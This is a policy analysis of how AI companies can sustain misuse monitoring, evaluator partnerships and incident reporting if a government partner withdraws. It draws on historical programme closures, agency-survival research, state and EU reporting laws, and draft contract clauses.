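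In the newest arrangement, outside evaluators work inside the companies. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the bank examiners who work inside large American banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

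The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence. Bank examiners work for a regulator and can't be sent away by the bank, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. These groups also specialise in what models can do and whether they behave safely, not in tracing fraud rings. They could still run seeded tests of a company's investigators if the agreements allow it, and this option would make such outside testing easier than any other on the list.

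### The options side by side

The judgements in this table are rough, and three of the seven hosts don't exist yet or have hardly begun.

| Host | Access to secrets | Companies' trust | Speed | Independence | Who can cut its money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Good in principle, but it handles software flaws, not misusers | Damaged in June 2026 | Opened in six weeks; reports may wait weeks or months | Low: the Treasury leads it | The administration or Congress |
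| AI-ISAC | Some, through its federal sponsors | Untested | Still not open | Depends on who runs it | The administration, if it pays |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | The best of the seven | Depends on the firewalls | Slow to build, then fast | Low, even if companies help to govern it | The administration or Congress |
| Industry body | None of its own | High among members | Fast | Low towards its members | The members |
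| Nonprofit | None without a government sponsor | Fair | Depends on staff | Depends on its donors | Donors, or members who stop paying |
| UK AI Security Institute | British secrets, and American ones only with consent | Fairly high | Fast for tests, slower for tips | High towards companies, moderate towards Washington | The British government |
| Evaluators inside companies | The company's secrets, not the government's | High, since the company chose them | Fast | Moderate: redactions and delays | Their funders; the company can also end their access |

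The hosts with the best access to classified information are ones a US president can close. A company preparing for a withdrawal would therefore do better to divide the work among several hosts than to look for one successor. It could share indicators of hacking and fraud through an industry body, have evaluators check how well it detects misuse, and seek nuclear and biological expertise from a second government before the need arises. Using two hosts adds little protection if the same government or donor pays for both.

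Large companies should also pay small companies' share. The MS-ISAC already does a little of this, giving free or cheaper membership to 254 of its 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million. Large AI companies have a partly selfish reason to do more, because someone who misuses a small developer's model without being stopped may use what they learn against a large developer.

### What no substitute supplies

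An industry body, a nonprofit or an embedded evaluator can do much of a government partner's work, but none of them can supply classified intelligence, because only a government can clear people to see it and decide which parts to release. METR's staff could measure how often Anthropic's nuclear classifier misses a test prompt, but they can't tell whether the NNSA's list of indicators lacks an item that only a weapons designer would think of. Retired experts can help up to a point, but they are still bound to secrecy.

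Companies that were getting little intelligence from their government partner lose less when it withdraws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for two-way sharing with AI companies but accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to pass on because it would reveal how the government got it. A company should check what its partner sent over the past year before deciding how much it has lost.

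The power to compel and arrest also has no substitute. An AI company can close a fraudster's account, and an industry body can make sure other companies do the same, but neither can search his flat, take him to court or make his bank hand over its records. A fraud ring that only loses accounts can keep opening new ones, so the companies end up banning the same people every few months.

The agency that arrests people is seldom the one that tests models or writes indicators, so a company can lose one partner and keep the other. The order that created the clearinghouse also directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A company should keep its own contacts at the FBI and in the police forces of countries where it has many users, instead of sending every referral through a partner that might leave. Losing the partner that makes arrests is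 less serious for cases involving foreign state hackers, because they could rarely be arrested anyway and the tips matter more.

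## Comparing the cost of upkeep with the cost of rebuilding

A government that closes a monitoring programme can usually reopen it later, and officials may propose a cut for that reason. Closing and reopening a programme saves money only if rebuilding is cheap and quick and little goes wrong in the meantime. Five past cases give some indication of how likely that is. The closest to pure monitoring are a famine warning system, a database of software flaws and the CIA's spy service. The other two, tuberculosis in New York and malaria, are often cited by campaigners but involved cuts to treatment and prevention as well as monitoring.

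### Famine warnings, software flaws and spies

FEWS NET, the US famine early warning network, forecasts hunger but leaves food delivery to other organizations. Its analysts in more than 20 countries look about eight months ahead. President Trump's halt to foreign aid took it offline in late January 2025, for the first time in its 40 years.

In March the government told Chemonics, the main contractor, that it could restart some of the work. By then Chemonics had laid off more than 60 per cent of its US staff and was waiting for at least $100 million the government owed it for past work (Mersie 2025, *Will the world's next famine go unseen?*). FEWS NET published one report in May, compared with dozens in a normal year (Mersie 2025, *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online*). The website returned in late June, and managers expected to cover every country again in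 October. The network was offline for five months, and on that timetable full coverage would come about seven months after the first permission to restart.

The network restarted quickly because of its staff. Tanya Boudreau, who leads the analysis, said in Michigan Public's *In 1985, famine led to Live Aid and a U.S. alert plan* (2025) that it had lost very few people. A new hire needs about six months of training. Many analysts had also kept watching their countries informally during the five-month closure, which they probably wouldn't do for four years.

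The cost of the restart is not publicly known, and no famine is known to have been missed because of the closure. FEWS NET (2025) promised to fill the gaps in its data. It can do this for rainfall and satellite images, but it can hardly recover what a family ate in March. The network also remained vulnerable after it reopened. In the summer of 2026 it stopped reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, and it had published nothing on Gaza since the previous autumn, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities, and that the three countries would return in September.

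The National Vulnerability Database had a shorter gap but recovered less well. Its analysts, who work for NIST under contract, take the software flaws listed in the CVE catalogue and add the details defenders need, such as each flaw's severity and the products it affects. CISA paid nearly $3.8 million towards this work in fiscal 2023, about half the database's funding, and did not renew the money for 2024. The analysts' contract ran out at about the same time. NIST had known since July 2022 that the contractor could not compete for the next one, because only small businesses could bid and a larger company had bought the contractor.

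Work on the National Vulnerability Database nearly stopped in February 2024. NIST signed a new contract in May, after three months without one, but the new team did not finish its training until November, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The database therefore went nine months without a full team. NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, which would have required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but it never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. The auditors considered one weekday a reasonable time to process flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and NIST took longer for 34 per cent of them.

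NIST's lawyers objected that the auditors had ignored a surge in reported flaws that came with the rise of AI. The surge helps explain why the backlog lasted, but not why it began, since the analysts had generally kept up until the contract lapsed. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to process every flaw and announced criteria for choosing which to process. CISA had started its own programme in May 2024 to do nearly the same work with the same contractor, and the auditors counted at least 21,000 tasks that both agencies had done.

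Rebuilding takes longest when the skills take years to learn. After the Cold War, the CIA shrank its clandestine service, whose officers recruit human sources. Only 25 trainees became new officers in 1995, according to the 9/11 Commission's final report, and a long-range rebuilding plan followed in 1998. In April 2004 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told the Commission that the agency needed another five years, which would make about eleven in all. Tenet had a motive to describe the damage as deep, because he was explaining why his agency had not stopped the attacks of September 2001. But the Commission itself estimated that a recruit needed five to seven years to reach full performance, and more money could not have shortened that by much. The CIA's spending on the rebuilding is secret.

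### New York's billion dollars

Two directors of New York City's tuberculosis programme recalled in CDC's *TB Notes* (2000) that a municipal fiscal crisis and a change in how the city received federal money led to cuts in the programme in the 1970s and 1980s. Cases reached their lowest point in 1978 and had nearly tripled by 1992. The cuts contributed to the rise, as did HIV, homelessness and immigration from countries with more tuberculosis.

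People who argue against health cuts often say that the episode cost a billion dollars, but they disagree on what the money paid for. Treatment Action Group (2018), an advocacy organisation, describes it as the cost of undoing the damage. Issues in Science and Technology's *Eliminating Tuberculosis* calls it the "monetary cost of losing control of TB". TB Online's *New York City struggling to contain rising TB cases* says the city spent the billion on expanding its control bureau from a low of 140 staff to more than 600.

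That last version is almost certainly wrong. According to NY City Lens, city, state and federal funding came to $40 million in 1992, at the height of the epidemic, and at that rate spending $1 billion would have taken 25 years. The billion was more plausibly the cost of the whole epidemic, including hospital care. In the mid-1990s GAO warned that national spending on treating tuberculosis could more than double, to $1.5 billion a year, so the country was then spending less than $750 million. New York had about a seventh of the country's cases in 1992, so its share would be roughly $100 million a year, or $1 billion over ten years.

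Even so, the billion dollars is not the price of lost monitoring, because the city never stopped counting cases. *Tuberculosis in New York City* (1995) reports that a check of the surveillance system found very few unreported cases. Treatment collapsed because staff reported cases and started treating the patients they could find, but then lost track of many of them. In Central Harlem, only 11 per cent of patients finished treatment.

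But the city's case counts, however accurate, did not show that drug resistance was rising. Incomplete treatment breeds drug-resistant bacteria, and the city surveyed for them in 1991 only after a clinic doctor became suspicious. The survey found that 19 per cent of cultures resisted the two main drugs, compared with about 3 per cent in 1984. An AI company could likewise count its bans correctly and overlook that the people it bans have become much better at misuse.

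After the city rebuilt its programme, TB cases began to fall in 1993, and drug-resistant cases dropped from 441 in 1992 to 38 in 1998. *The return on investment of TB contact tracing in New York City* (Goldwater, Harris and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to the cost of detection. In 2013 the programme traced 3,250 contacts of patients and prevented 64 cases, returning about $1.95 for every dollar spent. Some of the researchers work for the health department that runs the programme, and the estimate covers preventive treatment as well as detection. The return is a sound reason to keep tracing contacts, but it is far smaller than one would expect from the billion-dollar figure.

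### Malaria, and the closures that did no harm

*Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the literature and found 75 cases in 61 countries, between the 1930s and the 2000s, where malaria fell under a control programme and then returned. Of these, 68 (91 per cent) were attributed at least partly to a weakened programme, most often because of a lack of money. The evidence for these attributions is thin, because only 45 of the 273 suggested causes rested on detailed analysis. Of those 45, 27 were weakened programmes.

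Most of these programmes sprayed houses with insecticide, so closing them removed the protection itself. Sri Lanka is the closest example of a monitoring failure. Spraying had cut malaria cases there from 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The government then stopped spraying, as the WHO's eradication guidance advised, although surveillance had weakened and could not catch returning cases early. In 1969 there were 538,000 cases.

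Cohen and colleagues searched for "malaria" together with words such as "resurgence", so their review would have missed any programme that closed without consequences. They could count the resurgences that followed a weakened programme, but could not estimate how often weakening a programme leads to one. Direct evidence was also scarce, with few studies of withdrawing mosquito control and no finished randomised trial, according to *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination*.

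The closest available figure for how often malaria returns after a programme closes is encouraging. Of 50 programmes that eliminated malaria, Cohen and colleagues found later resurgences in only four. Some of the other 46, such as Taiwan's, had relied on foreign donors in places where malaria spreads easily. But these countries had eliminated the disease, and AI misuse has no equivalent of elimination. They are also not clean examples of closure, since Cohen and colleagues cite them as countries that sustained their control. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* describes a resurgence as "not inevitable" where countries have greatly reduced transmission or improved access to treatment, and keep those gains.

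The National Vulnerability Database offers a better example of a harmless closure. NIST used to work out its own severity score for every flaw. The Inspector General's office found that nearly 80 per cent of the organisations submitting flaws already supplied a score, and that CISA provided the rest. The scores weren't very consistent anyway. When the office had its own specialists independently score 69 flaws twice, the two scores agreed for 12 per cent of them. It estimated that NIST could free about $800,000 over two years by mostly ending its own scoring. NIST argued that the submitting organisations may give biased scores but offered no evidence of it, and in April 2026 it stopped routinely scoring flaws that already had a score. No harm has come to light so far, and the cut looks safe because the office had checked who else was scoring the flaws.

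Tuberculosis control in New York may be another case in which funding cuts had mild effects. Funding per patient fell by more than half between 2007 and 2018, according to Treatment Action Group, yet the New York City Health Department's *Tuberculosis in New York City* lists only 743 confirmed cases in 2025. The city had well over 3,000 a year in the early 1990s. However, TB Online describes rising cases and an underfunded bureau, so this assessment could change.

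### When closing pays

Suppose a monitoring unit costs *m* a year to maintain, stays closed for *T* years, and then takes *t* years to rebuild. Let *R* be the cost of rebuilding beyond ordinary upkeep, which is left out because the unit would have cost *m* a year during those *t* years even if it had never closed. Closing the unit then saves *mT* − *R*.

Against that stands the harm from finding threats late. If *L* is the expected loss per year, it runs through both the closure and the rebuilding, so it comes to (*T* + *t*) × *L*. Closing pays only if

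*L* < (*mT* − *R*) / (*T* + *t*)

Suppose a monitoring unit costs $10 million a year to maintain, closes for four years, and then takes two years and an extra $15 million to rebuild. The closure saves $25 million ($40 million in upkeep minus $15 million for rebuilding) but weakens detection for six years. It is worth it financially only if late detection costs less than about $4.2 million a year over that period. All these numbers are invented, although CAISI does get $10 million.

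With the same rebuilding cost, a one-year closure is not worthwhile, because it saves $10 million and costs $15 million. A ten-year closure is worthwhile if the yearly loss is below $7.1 million. As the closure gets longer, this threshold approaches the yearly upkeep. A unit that isn't worth its upkeep should therefore close permanently, and closing a useful unit temporarily is the expensive mistake. FEWS NET is an exception because it reopened within months, while the old staff could still come back, and *R* was probably small.

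A company can estimate *L* from the added detection delay. In a hypothetical year with 20 misuse campaigns that each run 15 days longer and do $10,000 of damage a day, the loss is $3 million, and the four-year closure costs $7 million less than upkeep. If the added delay is 30 days, the loss is $6 million and the closure costs $11 million more than upkeep. The decision can therefore depend on whether the delay is two weeks or a month, and few companies or agencies have records good enough to tell.

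Rare disasters make the comparison harder still. For a threat that could do $10 billion of damage, an added chance of 1 in 2,400 a year is enough to offset the $4.2 million, and nobody can measure a probability that small. The decision to close the unit or keep it open then depends on how much someone thinks AI adds to the danger of biological weapons, and the formula can't resolve disagreements about that.

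The saving also went to CISA, while the loss fell on users of NIST's database. NIST counted about 300,000 of them in one month of spring 2026, so CISA's $3.8 million comes to about $13 a year for each. Some of those users are probably machines, but if the backlog gave the average user even one extra hour of work, the country lost money on the cut.

New York and NIST both fared worse than the formula predicts. The formula doesn't count work left over from the gap, but NIST's unprocessed flaws piled up and the new team inherited them. It also holds the threat constant, but in New York the gap produced a more dangerous disease.

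### A small standing core

A middle course between full upkeep and closure is to keep a small team that can grow quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this team costs $3 million a year instead of $10 million, cuts the extra cost of rebuilding from $15 million to $5 million, and shortens the rebuilding to six months. Over four years, it would save $23 million compared with full upkeep, before counting any losses. The table compares it with closure over the same period.

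| Net gain over full upkeep, in $ millions | Yearly loss of 2 | Yearly loss of 6 | Yearly loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close completely | 13 | −11 | −35 |
| Core that prevents half the loss | 18.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Core that prevents none of it | 14 | −4 | −22 |

The core does better than complete closure in every column, but the comparison rests on assumptions that favor the core. A real core would do this well only if it kept people who still handle real cases, since skills fade without practice, and whatever nobody else supplies. In December 2024, for example, CISA stopped recording which products each flaw affects, partly because the work took so long, and that left NIST as the only government source.

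Expanding quickly depends on finishing the paperwork in advance. NIST's leaders moved extra money to the database more than a month after the work had stopped, and the division chief in charge had been unwilling to ask for it. New York's tuberculosis programme avoided the usual months of delay in hiring by having its own doctors and nurses carry out the medical examinations of new employees. A core team for misuse monitoring should have a contract it can expand, candidates who already hold clearances, and an agreed threshold, such as a detection delay above 45 days, that triggers extra money without a new decision.

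The size of the core team needed depends on how quickly it can train newcomers. If one experienced investigator can teach two newcomers at a time and the teaching takes six months, as at FEWS NET, a core of four becomes a team of twelve in half a year. A core of two needs a full year to reach twelve, because it has only six people after the first round. Investigators handle fewer cases while they teach, so detection may get worse before it improves.

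Cores usually fail because they shrink or because they get more work than they can handle. Swaziland's malaria programme was so successful that by the 1950s the disease no longer seemed a problem. By the end of the 1960s its staff had fallen from 36 to seven, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed. New York's 140 people were in effect a core, but they were too busy with new patients to search for those they had lost track of, and nobody let the staff grow. One long-time employee, asked about the rising numbers, said, "We thought that's just the way it was." Managers can also divert a core's money or staff to other work, as the NNSA did with the money for Fogbank's pilot plant and NIST did with its analysts during the backlog. If a core depends on membership fees, as MS-ISAC does today, its income won't rise just because the threat does.

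### Two years away from AI

Suppose the government closed a model-testing unit in January 2027 and reopened it in January 2029. The returning testers would face models they had never examined and people who had already learned to use them. Claude Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6, and the technique used in the September 2025 espionage campaign reached lone individuals within a year.

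A government partner that returned after two years would have lost more than up-to-date skills. Testers judge a new model partly against the last one they tested, so after a two-year gap they couldn't tell a sudden jump in capability from a steady climb. They would also have missed two years of misuse cases, including new tricks that company investigators had seen. For a while the government partner would learn more from the companies than it taught them, which would put it in a weak position to ask for access.

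Rebuilding to the old size may not be enough either. The Inspector General's office projected more than 60,000 new software flaws for 2026, about as many as NIST could process in a year at its best monthly rate. By mid-November the total had passed 100,000, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. A growing threat can also turn the savings from a closure into a loss. If the yearly loss in the four-year example starts at $2 million and rises by half each year, it adds up to about $42 million over the six years. The closure then loses $17 million overall, whereas it would have saved $13 million if the yearly loss had stayed constant.

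Fast change can also make a closure cheaper, because much of the knowledge a closed unit loses would have gone out of date anyway. AI tools can speed up training and casework, and the government could hire outside evaluators who kept working during the closure. These arguments are good for cybersecurity but weaker for nuclear weapons. Even so, the government employs nuclear weapons scientists whether or not they test chatbots. In a closure, those scientists would mainly lose their practice with the models, and one short test of each major release would preserve most of it.

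The government could check whether such a core is large enough with a timed yearly drill, in which the core calls up its reserves and tests a model it has not seen. If the drill takes longer than two months, the time between Anthropic's releases in early 2026, the core will not finish testing one model before the next is released.

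## Writing commitments that survive a change of government

Even a cheap permanent monitoring program depends on whoever wins the next election. A company can look at which public bodies have survived governments hostile to them and draft its agreements accordingly.

### How long agencies and programmes last

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) used the US government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them had been terminated by the end of 1997. That is 59 per cent, although the article gives 62. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it, or changed its name, location and functions together. Political scientists had long assumed that government agencies were almost never terminated.

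He estimated that an agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Agencies created by Congress were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action.

The 67 per cent is a relative increase on a low base. In Lewis's data about 4 per cent of agencies closed in an average year, or roughly 3 per cent under a friendly president and 5 per cent under an opposing one. At those rates, about 18 per cent of agencies would close over a four-year term under an opposing president and about 11 per cent under a friendly one.

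Most partners will therefore still exist after a change of government, but they may no longer do the work. Lewis's method counts both the NNSA and CAISI as survivors, although the NNSA may have stopped testing Claude and CAISI has stopped publishing reviews of American models.

A second article by Lewis, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), examines which agency designs last longest. In his statistical model, each design feature multiplies an agency's lifetime. The multipliers in this table follow from his estimates.

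| Feature | Multiplies the agency's lifetime by about |
|---|---|
| Exempt from the normal White House budget review | 4.1 |
| Seats that the law divides between the parties | 3.2 |
| Regulates an industry | 2.6 |
| Created by Congress | 1.6 |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 1.5 |
| Run by a commission instead of a single head | 0.5 |

Agencies exempt from the budget review had an estimated 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20 per cent for the others. But only 39 agencies had that exemption and only 23 had divided seats, and agencies often had several of these features, so it is hard to tell which one helped. Congress may also have protected the agencies it cared about most, which might have lasted anyway. Lewis tried to allow for this by controlling for the type of work and the politics of the time.

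Fixed terms had the weakest estimate of the protective features, and the law has since become less favorable to them. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress could not shield members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will, though the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently the same day. A fixed term for the head of an AI testing agency would therefore probably offer very little protection. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* argues that protection from dismissal has always been only one part of independence, alongside features such as a clear legal mandate.

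Lewis explains the pattern by noting that agencies shielded from the president tend to make policy that Congress can accept, so Congress has little reason to close them. A testing centre that reports to Congress as well as to the White House gains possible defenders in Congress, as CAISI did with Senator Budd.

Independence can also leave an agency without political allies. *The Independent Agency Myth* (Devins and Lewis, 2023) calls the smaller independent agencies the "orphans" of an overburdened government and recommends moving them into the executive branch, where they would get legal representation and a place in the president's plans. An independent CAISI with $10 million a year would probably be in the same position.

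A testing arrangement is more like a programme than an agency. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that they found high rates of cuts, alterations and closures, which rose when Congress changed hands and spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration. The study covers formally established domestic programmes, so it would not include an informal exchange of tips. Congress changes hands again in January 2027, which puts programmes that the outgoing majority favoured at more risk.

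### Eight instruments in order of strength

The table ranks the ways a government can commit itself, from easiest to hardest to undo. The order is a judgement about American practice.

| Instrument | Who can undo it, and how | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal promise | The speaker or a colleague, the same day | The commerce secretary's "We trust Anthropic", which a Pentagon official undercut a day later |
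| Voluntary pledge | Either side, by ignoring it | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| Agency agreement | The agency's head, subject to any notice period | CAISI's testing agreements |
| Executive order | The president, with a signature | President Biden's AI order of 2023, which lasted 15 months |
| Treaty | The president, usually after a notice period | US membership of the WHO, which ended in January 2026, a year after notice |
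| Law with an end date | Congress, by failing to agree in time | The 2015 sharing law, which has lapsed twice |
| Permanent law with yearly money | Congress, through the budget; officials, by not hiring | The law that set up the NNSA |
| Law with its own income | Congress, by changing the law | Port inspections for foreign pests and animal diseases, which travellers and shippers pay for through fees |

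American presidents have left treaties without asking Congress, but they cannot repeal a statute on their own, so a treaty may be less durable than many people would expect. A treaty mainly adds a notice period, and a year's notice is a long time in AI. It also binds the other countries, which may carry on without the one that left.

The ranking doesn't account for the risk that a body's own income will fall suddenly. The inspection fees collapsed in 2020, when air travel dropped, and Congress had to intervene. A levy on AI companies would be steadier, but a monitoring body that depended on it might hesitate to offend the companies that paid the most.

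Stronger instruments are also harder to obtain, and getting a law passed can require weakening it. Scheffler (2024) studied parts of the Affordable Care Act that Congress or the courts later removed, and traced some of the losses to what he calls "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs". The end date of the 2015 sharing law fits this pattern.

A company doesn't need the strongest instrument for everything. Tips can rest on an agreement, because officials who want to send them need little more than permission. Protection from lawsuits needs a law. A pledge is useful for starting something more durable. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies, including a commitment to share information about risks. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), 15 companies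 signed in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. That page is now in an archive, but the Frontier Model Forum, which four of the signatories founded in July 2023, is still working. Its members signed their information-sharing agreement after Biden had left office.

### What the White House accord commits anyone to

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page text with four layers of control. A company should monitor its frontier models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the monitoring and detection are effective. An outside auditor should also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee it all.

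The December deadlines cover these four goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord would not sustain any sharing of indicators if a federal partner withdrew. It sets up checks within each company, and nothing in Mascellino's account requires a signatory to tell the government, a competitor or a victim about a misuser. His list of the risks the accord names also omits nuclear weapons, the subject on which companies depend most on the government.

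The accord may still help indirectly. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could include a common format for indicators. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the FTC co-leads the task force with the director of national intelligence. The FTC co-wrote the 2014 antitrust statement on cybersecurity, so its chairman is well placed to seek an update that covers AI misuse. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but until then the next president can drop the accord without announcing anything.

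### Who has to report, to whom and how fast

Reporting duties in state and European law are sturdier, because a US president cannot repeal them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

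New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two and also starts in 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

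The EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most of the large American developers have signed, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

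The next table applies these rules to three cases. The first is the espionage campaign of September 2025. In the second, someone asks a model detailed questions about producing a toxin, but no attack follows. In the third, an attacker uses a model's expert help to release a toxin that seriously injures 60 people. No court has tested the table's answers, which are interpretations of the legal texts.

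| Duty to report | Espionage campaign | Toxin questions | Toxin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Probably not | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Perhaps, as a cybersecurity breach | No | Yes |
| White House accord | No | No | No |

California counts misuse only once it has caused a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, which may exclude the espionage campaign, because its operators approved the important steps themselves. New York's definitions largely follow California's. The threshold of 10^26 operations could also exclude a dangerous model trained with less computation.

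Under these laws, state offices would still receive reports of disasters and some accidents, such as a developer losing control of a model, after a federal partner left. They would never receive reports of ordinary misuse, which is nearly all misuse. The audits in Illinois and the safety frameworks that all three states require are company paperwork, though an audit might find that a monitoring team has stopped looking for something. California's whistleblower protection could also expose such a change, because an investigator who saw her company quietly drop its biological monitoring could tell the state without losing her job if the danger were serious enough.

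These duties also don't require any public body to warn other companies, as the lost partner's tips used to do. California can pass incident reports to other agencies, including federal ones, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary every year, but a hacking technique can spread to every kind of attacker within a year. A state legislature could fix part of this problem at little expense by requiring its office to send developers an anonymous description of each technique within a few days.

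The federal government could also block state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and Congress could override them.

### Three federal bills

Congress is considering three major proposals, and any that has not passed by January 3, 2027 will have to start again in the new Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

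- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is a rule about accidents and not about misuse.

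The SAFE AI Act's provision for evaluators is the one most likely to keep information about misuse flowing, since officials working inside a company could hear about new cases early and might be able to warn others. The draft would need to explicitly allow this, because evaluators whose job is to test models may have no authority to pass on what investigators find. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

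A regulator under any of the three bills should be a more lasting partner than CAISI, which the Commerce Department set up itself. By Lewis's estimates, a regulatory agency created by Congress lasts about four times as long as an agency with neither feature. But the new regulator would belong to the same department as CAISI, so a company that fell out with the commerce secretary could have trouble with both.

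### Clauses for a partnership agreement

Until Congress acts, much of what a company gets from a government partner will depend on a short agreement. American courts seldom order an agency to continue a partnership, and at best they award money. A clause is useful because it settles in advance a question that officials would otherwise have to settle in a crisis.

| Clause | Possible wording | Failure it prevents |
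|---|---|---|
| Notice period | "Either side may leave on six months' written notice. Testing continues until then." | Work that stops overnight, or that may or may not have stopped |
| Separation from purchasing | "A dispute over the sale or use of the company's products does not suspend this agreement. Testing a model is not a purchase." | A quarrel over a military contract that ends nuclear safety tests |
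| Custody of data | "The company keeps the indicators and labelled examples. The agency returns any user data." | A classifier that nobody can retrain; private conversations left in government files |
| Right to publish | "Either side may publish the date of the last test and the fact that testing has ended." | A withdrawal that outsiders discover a year later, or never |
| Named successor | "If this office closes, its duties pass to the office that takes over its function, and until then to the deputy named below." | Questions that nobody answers |
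| Second partner | "If no test takes place within 60 days of a request, the company may give its own test material to the partner named below." | A search for a replacement that starts only after the loss |

A six-month notice period is a compromise. It is long enough to train a newcomer, at least at the pace of FEWS NET, and would have covered both models that Anthropic released in early 2026. A president can still order an agency to stop immediately. But presidential orders usually tell agencies to act consistently with applicable law, and a signed notice period gives an agency's lawyers a reason to arrange a proper handover. A government with an urgent security reason will insist on an exception, but it should have to state the reason in writing and pass on any dangerous finding before it withdraws.

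The separation clause responds to the federal break with Anthropic. Other companies could need it too, because the government is both a customer and a tester for several of them. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports Pentagon agreements with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Google, Microsoft and xAI also have testing agreements with CAISI. The clause has to bind the company as well as the government, or the company could withhold a new model from the testers to get better terms on a contract. The sentence on purchases keeps an order against "using" a company's technology from covering the people who test it for dangers.

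Custody commitments are harder to keep than their wording suggests, because federal agencies must follow record-keeping laws and often cannot simply delete or return a file. A company can avoid most of the problem by sending synthetic examples wherever they are adequate.

The right to publish covers dates but not findings, so a government has little reason to object on security grounds. The clause departs from current practice. Only participating companies will know the details of the White House's testing framework, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it. A government can abandon a secret process without outsiders noticing, and it is hard to hold a later government to one.

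The successor clause should pass the commitment to whichever agency takes over the function because, as Lewis notes, Washington usually hands a closed agency's functions to another agency. Naming a single official would be a mistake in an office like CAISI, which had several heads in 2026 alone.

A government is least likely to sign the last clause, since it can read like a threat. A company can get most of the benefit by making a separate agreement with the second partner, ideally one in another country. It can then hand over its own prompts, logs of past tests and unclassified indicators, but not anything the first government still controls. The second partner should run one small test every year, so that it and the company have worked together before the first real request.

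The six clauses are easiest to get while both sides want something. CAISI has already renegotiated its 2024 agreements once, and the next administration will probably want to do so again. A company should have its draft ready by then.

### Should a commitment outlast an election?

Voters may elect a president to end such arrangements, and a commitment designed to outlast that president overrides their choice. Lewis illustrates this problem with Harry Truman, who as a senator wanted to keep the regulation of waterways out of presidents' reach, and as president complained about the fragmented transport policy that resulted. The Supreme Court's majority in Slaughter gave presidents back much of that control. People who think the FBI's contacts with social media companies went too far would add that a programme with good safeguards on paper may still need to be stopped quickly.

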